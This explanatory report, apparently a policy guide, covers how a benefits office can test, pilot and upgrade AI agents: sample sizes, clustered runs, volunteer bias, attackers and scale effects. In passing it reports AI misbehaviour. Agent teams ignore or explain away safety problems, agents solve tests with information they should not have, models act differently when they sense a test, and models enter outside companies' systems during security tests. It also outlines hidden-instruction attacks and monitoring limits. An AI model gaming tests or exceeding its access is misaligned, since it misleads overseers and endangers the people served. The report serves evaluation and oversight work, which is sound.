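Dividing the work among several agents can change the results even if they all use the model the office has already tested. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, and the researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would favour.

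With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another of the study's tasks, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models. An office that tests a team on one model and finds it as cautious as a single agent therefore can't assume that the same team will be safe on a newer model.

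The researchers trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they found. Reviewing each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the project.

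Filling in a benefits form doesn't usually require choosing between safety and cost, so the size of these drops may not carry over, but the mechanism could. Suppose the office uses one agent to read documents, another to fill in the form and a third to check it. The second agent notices that a payslip has a stranger's name on it, but assumes that the first has dealt with it. Testing each agent separately would miss this problem, so the office can plant such a payslip in an application, run all three agents together and see whether any of them stops it.

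### GOV.UK Chat's change of model

GOV.UK Chat only answers questions, but its history shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of a new model. The Government Digital Service used OpenAI's technology for the first experiment in 2023. *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), an engineering record, shows that Claude was composing the answers by July 2025. That October, a minister told Parliament that the team had considered models from several suppliers and was evaluating Claude (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025).

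In the 2025 app pilot, the Government Digital Service concentrated its retesting on areas it had changed significantly since the web pilot. It reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions and asked 144 people for feedback on different answer speeds and ways of presenting answers. Speed mattered because the latest models were more powerful but slower. The team had also tested open-source models, and chose the one that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable time.

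The team credits the rise in accuracy from 76 to 90 per cent to both its data scientists and advances in the models, but gives no separate figure for the change of model. Over the same period, it also moved from an early prototype built with open-source tools to a new application on Amazon's cloud, and taught the chatbot to ask clarifying questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much each change contributed. The 508 blocked attempts at misuse are a total for both pilots, so they don't show whether the newer version was harder to trick.

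The team needs to know why the answers improved before its next upgrade, because replacing the model is riskier if the current one accounts for most of the gain. It could have tested this by putting the same questions to the previous and current models with everything else unchanged. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar comparison on a larger scale. It tested several companies' models on more than 22,000 invented citizen questions, using GOV.UK as the source of correct answers.

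The team did set up the system in a way that makes such comparisons easier. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official public record of the tool, says the software that manages each conversation runs on GOV.UK's own infrastructure and the Anthropic model is in a GOV.UK account on Amazon's cloud. The team built the system to allow upgrades to new models and says it regularly reviews its choice of model. It also kept measuring results after release. In the first months, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and accuracy matched the 90 per cent reached in testing, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

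### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the old version enters a wrong income figure in 1 per cent of runs, and the office wants to know if an upgrade has raised this to 3 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two failure rates, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

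*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. At 200 real applications a month, 765 runs would take nearly four months, so the office has to do most of this testing in the sandbox. With only 200 runs per version, it would miss this threefold rise about 70 per cent of the time, and might misleadingly report that the upgrade had made "no significant difference".

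The office can reduce the number of cases it needs by testing both versions on the same ones. Only cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better, and there are fewer of these when both versions tend to fail on the same cases.

| How often the new version repeats the old one's failures | Cases needed, with one run on each version |
|---|---|
| Only by chance | About 770 |
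| Half the time | About 585 |
| Always | About 390 |

In the last row, the office would expect about eight cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and none of the reverse. Six such cases, with none of the reverse, would be enough to suggest that the versions differ. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all six favouring the same version would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent.

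That row is optimistic because an agent's results vary from run to run, so a saving of a quarter is more plausible than a half. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten variations on Mrs Lim's application provide less evidence than applications from ten different families, because one weakness could make the agent fail every variation.

Testers should run both versions in the same week on the same copy of the form. If they compare today's results with ones from March, a change to the form could look like a change in the model. Testers can run both versions only if the old one is still available, so the pilot agreement should require the company to keep it running for at least two months after it offers a replacement.

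### When to upgrade

Regression tests take little staff time to repeat once the office has written them. If the office runs 585 cases on both versions, a program grades all 1,170 runs, and officers check a tenth of them at ten minutes each, the checking takes about 20 hours. Writing the 585 cases would take 195 hours at 20 minutes each, so the office should save every useful failure from the live service and turn it into an invented case.

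Postponing an upgrade also has risks. The old version may keep making mistakes that the new one avoids, attackers have longer to study it, and the company may stop fixing it. But an office that accepts every release may spend its time testing and never collect enough real runs on any version to pass a gate.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the version for each stage of the pilot and consider upgrades at the stage gates, with exceptions for serious security faults. The company shouldn't be able to change versions automatically. The office could also test a second supplier's model once or twice a year, so that it has some evidence about a replacement if it has to switch models as quickly as the State Department did.

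### The danger of a fixed test set

An office that uses the same tests for every upgrade will gradually fit the agent to those tests. Suppose engineers write 20 versions of the instructions, each of which would succeed on 90 per cent of all possible cases. On a set of 100 cases, the best of the 20 will typically score about 95 by luck. If the engineers keep that version and report its score, the agent will appear to have improved by five points, although its true success rate is still 90 per cent.

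The agent may also have seen the test answers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of models' training data. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solved test tasks using information they weren't meant to have. The office should therefore store its answer sheets where the agent can't reach them, and check the trajectories of surprisingly good runs.

Fixed tests are especially weak against attackers, who change their methods when one stops working. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, warns that tests using predefined attacks create a false sense of security. He also reports that some attacks on one model work on others, so old attacks can still work on a new model. Testers should keep the attacks that worked before and, for each major upgrade, give a specialist a few days to invent new ones.

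For ordinary cases, the office's secret set of applicants gives some protection, but it becomes less useful over time because engineers learn something each time they hear whether a version passed. Caseworkers can replace part of the set every few months with new families based on the problems they are seeing. Scores from different years won't be comparable, but the office can still compare two versions fairly by running both on the current set.

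## What a pilot can show about risk in full use

Suppose the benefits office's agent has passed its gates. Over three months, 600 invited applicants have used it, and reviewers have found no grave failures. The minister now wants to know whether to open it to everyone, which would mean about 100,000 applications a year. The clean record is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence that full use would be safe than the minister may think.

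### Four claims about a failure

When officials say that a pilot "showed the risk is low", they may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence. The table uses the example of an agent that sends a family's address to a stranger. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: the failure can happen | The agent can send an address to a stranger | One confirmed case |
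| Test rate: it happens this often under test | It did so in 2 of 3,000 sandbox runs | A count of failures and runs, a fixed definition of failure, and a known way of choosing the cases |
| Service rate: it will happen this often in full use | It will do so in about 67 of 100,000 applications | Signs that real cases, users and attackers resemble those in the test, and later a random sample of live runs |
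| Acceptability: the total harm is acceptable | The help that other families get justifies those 67 cases | The service rate, the harm in each case, who suffers it, how today's service compares, and a decision by an accountable official |

One failure shows that the agent can fail in that way, as long as someone has checked that the agent caused it and not a broken test tool. A record with no failures doesn't show that such a failure is impossible, and by itself it doesn't establish any of the other claims either. If the office knows how many runs it did, it can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in testing, but only under assumptions that may be wrong.

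Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes both arithmetic and judgement. If 2 per cent of the agent's forms contain a wrong income figure and officers catch nine out of ten of those errors, 200 families in 100,000 are left with an error. If each ends up owing $1,380, as in Mrs Lim's example, they owe $276,000 in total. That might be better than the office manages today, but the debts might fall almost entirely on shift workers with irregular pay, which an average would not show. Whether that is fair is a matter of judgement that more test runs can't settle.

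A rate also needs a clear unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from the published safety results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they need the rate per response, which the results don't give. The benefits office could make the same mistake by reporting leaks per session instead of per family. If each family needs four sessions to finish its form, as Mrs Lim does, a leak in one session out of 1,000 means a leak for about four families in 1,000.

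### When 300 runs count as 81

After 300 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate, if the runs are independent and resemble future cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies related limits for agents with dangerous capabilities, warns that audits don't test such assumptions and that the results can change substantially when the assumptions don't hold.

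Test runs are often not independent because testers reuse material. Suppose the 300 runs covered 30 types of page, such as a supermarket's payslip or a handwritten tenancy agreement, with ten runs on each. The ten results for each type will tend to be similar.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if results on the same type of page are no more alike than results on different types, and 1 if they are always identical. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual correction, called the design effect, which dates from survey research in the 1960s. With *m* runs on each type of page, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If the correlation is 0.3:

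design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

effective number of runs = 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81

upper limit ≈ 3 / 81 ≈ 3.7%

The office can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3.7 per cent, or 3,700 failures in 100,000 applications instead of 1,000. The next table shows how this limit depends on the way testers use their runs.

| Types of page | Runs on each | Total runs | Effective runs | Upper limit |
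|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 98 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

Ten times as many runs on the same pages barely lower the limit, while adding 70 types of page cuts it by more than half without extra runs. However many runs there are on one type of page, they can never count for more than 1/*ρ* independent runs, or about 3.3 here. Repeated grading is limited in a similar way. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings, so asking a grading model ten times whether a form is safe is a poor substitute for asking a second officer.

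The figure of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With about 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Filling in a benefits form is a very different task, so the office would need its own estimate. It can't estimate the correlation from runs without failures, because they all have the same outcome, but it could use a more common failure, such as wrong income figures.

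The 3.7 per cent limit is also an approximation, because the design effect corrects a variance and using it to reduce the number of runs is a rough shortcut. A fuller calculation has to assume how the failure rate varies between types of page. One common assumption, a beta distribution, gives a limit of about 2.3 per cent. Under either calculation, the office has ruled out much less than "300 clean runs" suggests, and it shouldn't let a gate depend on the exact figure.

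### Volunteers and the public

The 600 applicants all agreed to take part, and people who find forms hardest are among the least likely to agree. Pilots can also exclude people by design. GOV.UK Chat's 2025 app pilot used a test version for iPhones, so it could reveal little about people with other phones or no phone.

A pilot that relies on volunteers can understate the error rate in full use if the volunteers differ from applicants as a whole. In an invented example, an agent gets income wrong for 1 per cent of applicants with one regular job and 8 per cent of those with irregular pay. If 10 per cent of the volunteers have irregular pay, the pilot's error rate is 1.7 per cent. If 40 per cent of all applicants do, the rate in full use will be 3.8 per cent. The agent would therefore pass a gate set at a 2 per cent error rate, even though its rate in full use would be above that limit.

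The office can correct for this by measuring the error rate in each group and weighting it by the group's share of all applicants. That works only if each group is large enough. If the office finds no errors in the cases of 20 volunteers with irregular pay, the true error rate for that group could still be 14 per cent. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, volunteers may be more willing to phone when a figure looks odd, which would make the agent seem safer than it is.

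The pilot's staff and technical support may also be unrepresentative. A pilot tends to attract the most interested officers, and the company's engineers are on hand to answer questions. A district that joins a year later may rely on two new recruits with only a help desk to call. The office should run the last stage of the pilot in at least one ordinary district, with no extra support.

### Attackers have little reason to come early

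Attackers have little to gain from a trial with 600 users. Someone who spends a month on an attack that diverts one payment in 1,000 will probably gain nothing from the trial, but could expect 100 payments a year from the full service. The office can therefore learn almost nothing about later attacks from the absence of attacks in the pilot.

Real services attract abuse of this kind. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) includes cases of people in Brazil seeking disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, as well as a few organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

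Planted attacks fill part of the gap, but their success rate doesn't mean the same thing as an ordinary error rate. If testers try 100 wordings of a hidden instruction and the agent obeys only one, but does so every time, the measured success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who finds that wording will use it every time and succeed in close to 100 per cent of attempts until someone blocks it.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes observing no failures from guaranteeing something about the failure rate. It finds that the zero and near-zero results AI developers have published measure different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and judged each over 30 attempts. Without the number of trials or a rounding rule, a reported 0 per cent doesn't show that there were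 no failures, because one failure in 300 runs is 0.3 per cent, which rounds to zero.

### Behaviour under test

Models can often recognise that they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose contact authors work for the British government, explains that a test can therefore overstate or understate how well a model would behave in real use. A model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has concluded that a simulation has no real consequences.

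It is less clear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and acting differently as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study, which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

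The benefits office can't resolve this research question, but it can use shadow running to compare the agent's error rate on real applications with its rate on similar invented ones. If the agent leaks surplus details twice as often on real cases, the sandbox figures are a poor guide to full use, whatever the reason. The real cases might be harder, so testers should match real and invented cases by household size, type of income and number of documents. They can rely more on the restricted login than on the sandbox figures, because it blocks a change of bank details whether or not the model identifies the situation as a test.

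### Harms too rare for a pilot

A pilot with 600 applicants is too small to reveal a grave harm that happens once in 10,000 applications, although the full service would produce about ten such cases a year. Testers can instead study the steps that lead to the harm. For a planted instruction to send an applicant's address to a stranger, the instruction has to get past the company's filter, the agent has to obey it, and the browser has to reach a web address outside its list. If these steps happen in 2 per cent, 5 per cent and 1 per cent of tests, multiplying the rates gives one leak in 100,000 attempts. Each step needs only hundreds or a few thousand tests, which is practical in a sandbox.

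Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one still holds once the earlier steps have failed. A wording that gets past the filter may also be unusually likely to work on the agent, so testers should measure how often the agent follows the wordings that got through. If it follows half of them rather than 5 per cent, the risk is ten times higher. The result also covers only the routes that someone has thought of.

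### Effects that appear only at scale

Some risks depend on how many people use the service, so even a perfect record of individual runs can't reveal them. For example, the office controlled demand during the pilot by inviting 600 people, but it won't control how many families apply once the service opens.

Making a service easier to use tends to increase demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston that led to a 33 per cent rise in reports. If the benefits office saw a similar rise, it would get 133,000 applications instead of 100,000. At 35 minutes each, the extra applications would take 19,250 hours a year, the work of about a dozen full-time officers. Many of the new applicants would be families who had always qualified but had given up on the form. Reaching them would be a success for the service, but the office would not have staffed or budgeted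 for it.

Applicants also have their own AI tools. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for AI-driven surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain a public service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 potential cases in 11 of them, in fields such as courts, benefits and freedom of information. In 87 per cent of cases, the main mechanism was legally sophisticated text that people easily produced with a chatbot and then submitted themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own had not yet become a visible cause.

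The researchers classed 90 per cent of cases as increases in the complexity of requests and 60 per cent as increases in their number, with half showing both. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A benefits office that limited each family to one application a month would gain little protection against submissions that long.

The evidence supports a warning but not a forecast. The study included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change. Fewer than one in 20 of the 2,288 candidate services met this and the other criteria. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore makes no claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. It describes the effects so far as moderate and operational collapse as unlikely, because governments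 can usually stop a surge with fees, limits or in-person appointments.

Those measures deter poorer and less digitally confident people most, and in many places charging for a welfare application is illegal. An office that launched an agent to help people like Mrs Lim could end up closing its online form because too many people used it.

Scale can also weaken the controls that worked in the pilot. Suppose the agent's error rate stays the same, with income wrong on 2 per cent of forms, but the surge leaves officers less time to check them, and they now catch seven errors in ten instead of nine. With 133,000 applications, about 800 families would have a wrong figure instead of about 270.

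The agent can also make the same mistake in every district on the same morning, whereas an officer who misunderstands a new rule gets only her own cases wrong. A mistake that affects 5 per cent of families and goes unnoticed for ten working days would affect about five families in the pilot and 200 in full use. The weekly sample should therefore include every district, and a rule change should reach a few districts before the rest.

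### Why a record may be clean

Even a long record without failures can have several explanations, and some of them stop applying as soon as the office changes the model or opens the service.

| Explanation | How the office can check | When it stops being reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles the risk well | Give it tempting cases and confirm from the trajectory that it met the temptation | When the model or the task changes |
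| It got stuck before the risky step | Count the untested criteria separately, as Baek and colleagues did | When it becomes more competent |
| It isn't capable of the harm | Try a stronger model on the same task | At the next upgrade |
| A control stopped it | Count blocked attempts, and switch off one control at a time in the sandbox | When someone loosens the control or finds a way round it |
| Nobody attacked it | Pay someone to try | When the service becomes worth attacking |
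| Reviewers missed the failure | Plant failures and see how many they find | It never was reassuring |

A review of a much larger risk shows why it matters what keeps a risk low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing has gone wrong so far. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but nothing was redacted and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

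METR used the same reasoning in an earlier review. In 2025, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. A benefits office faces smaller dangers, but it should also ask whether its agent has avoided harm because of limited ability. If the agent has never opened another family's file because it can't navigate the case system, the next version may open one.

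Failures can also go unnoticed until someone searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models got into outside companies' systems during security tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents that the company had not known about. In August, a fourth incident turned up in a set of records the search had missed, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

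### The case for pilots

A critic could argue that pilots mainly produce false confidence because they differ from full use in so many ways. A three-month trial with volunteers and attentive staff gives the minister a good headline, and the partners have their own reasons to want one. Stopping the rollout is then harder than if there had been no trial.

That criticism is fair when a pilot's only result is "no serious incidents". But pilots are good at showing that a failure can happen, because one instance is enough. The Singapore partners learned that their agent entered personal details that the form didn't need, and GOV.UK Chat's team learned that people trusted answers too much because of the website they appeared on. Either problem would have been hard to estimate from desk research alone. Singaporean minister Josephine Teo made a similar point in July 2026, saying that the risks of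 agents are not yet well understood and that the government has to learn from its partners' experience (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

Pilots also limit the harm done while the office learns. If the agent makes a serious error on 2 per cent of applications, a pilot with 600 applicants affects about 12 families, while a year of full use would affect 2,000. An officer can phone 12 families in a day and correct their cases by hand.

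A pilot tests the office as well as the agent. It shows whether complaints reach the right person, whether the duty officer can cancel the agent's login at night, and whether the head of casework will hold back a launch. These results may carry over to full use better than error rates do, because the same staff respond to problems when the model changes. They still need testing at a larger scale, since a person who can handle five complaints a week can't handle 500.

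It is even possible to get a formal guarantee from pilot data. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' checks on pilot answers to choose a rule for when AI answers can go out without human review. The method considers many candidate rules, which differ in how high an answer must score and how many rounds of attempts the AI gets. Experts judge a sample of the answers that each rule would release. Among the rules that pass a statistical test, the method picks the one expected to automate the most work. Its guarantee has this form:

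Pr(error rate among released answers ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

An office that set *α* at 2 per cent and *δ* at 5 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of choosing a rule whose released answers were wrong more than 2 per cent of the time. This is much better than picking a cut-off because it looks sensible. But the guarantee covers only tasks like those in the pilot, so it is strong evidence about the test rate but applies to the service rate only if later applicants are similar. It also treats minor and serious errors alike.

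The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore defends controlled testing and gradual real-world use as ways to build confidence and trust in agents. This is persuasive because the expansion is gradual. Predicting risk at 5,000 applicants from a pilot with 600 takes much less extrapolation than predicting it at 100,000, and the office can check its prediction before expanding again. A good pilot can therefore justify the next limited expansion, but rarely an immediate move to full use.

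### Making the inference stronger

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the agent. If overpayments rise after the launch, the cause might be the agent, a new benefit rule or higher winter unemployment. If the office picks the first districts at random, it can compare them with the waiting districts for six months, counting overpayments, appeals and abandoned applications in both. If it opens the agent to everyone in the chosen districts, it can also see whether applications increase, which an invitation-only pilot can't show.

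Such a comparison needs many districts as well as many applications. Detecting a rise in wrong income figures from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,800 applications in each group, even if the applications are independent. Applications from the same district resemble each other, and even a tiny correlation matters when each district contributes many applications. With 500 applications from each of ten districts and a correlation of only 0.01 within districts, the design effect is about 6, so the 5,000 applications provide as much information as roughly 830 independent ones. Taking 250 applications from each of 20 districts instead would raise that figure to about 1,430.

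The office should also hire outside attackers, tell them how the system works, and let them see which attempts fail and try again, because real attackers will also learn from their failures. Paying them for each new weakness gives them a reason to keep going. Their report should include how long it took to find the first successful attack and whether it worked repeatedly. "Two specialists found a reliable attack after nine days" is more useful than a success rate over 1,000 attempts that were mostly variations on one idea. If they find nothing, the office still learns how much effort the agent withstood.

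Publishing even one confirmed failure shows other councils using the same agent that it can happen to them. Estimating a failure rate requires more detail, such as "3 wrong income figures in 400 drafts, each from a different family, with two officers grading every draft". The report should also give the model version, the safeguards in use and how the office chose the families. A council with many more self-employed applicants can then judge how far the rate applies to its own work.

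Monitoring after the rollout tests the service rate directly. Evaluators already use this kind of evidence. In its review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. But incident records include only harms that somebody notices and reports. Mrs Lim may never learn that a wrong figure reduced her payment, so the office has to keep checking a random sample.

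Before the launch, the office should write down the error rate it expects officers to find when they sample forms. Suppose it predicts from the pilot that at most 2 per cent of forms will have wrong income figures, and officers then find errors in 35 of the first 1,000 forms they sample. The true rate is probably between about 2.5 and 4.8 per cent, so the prediction was too low. The office should return to the previous stage and find out which applicants, pages or working conditions the pilot had left out.
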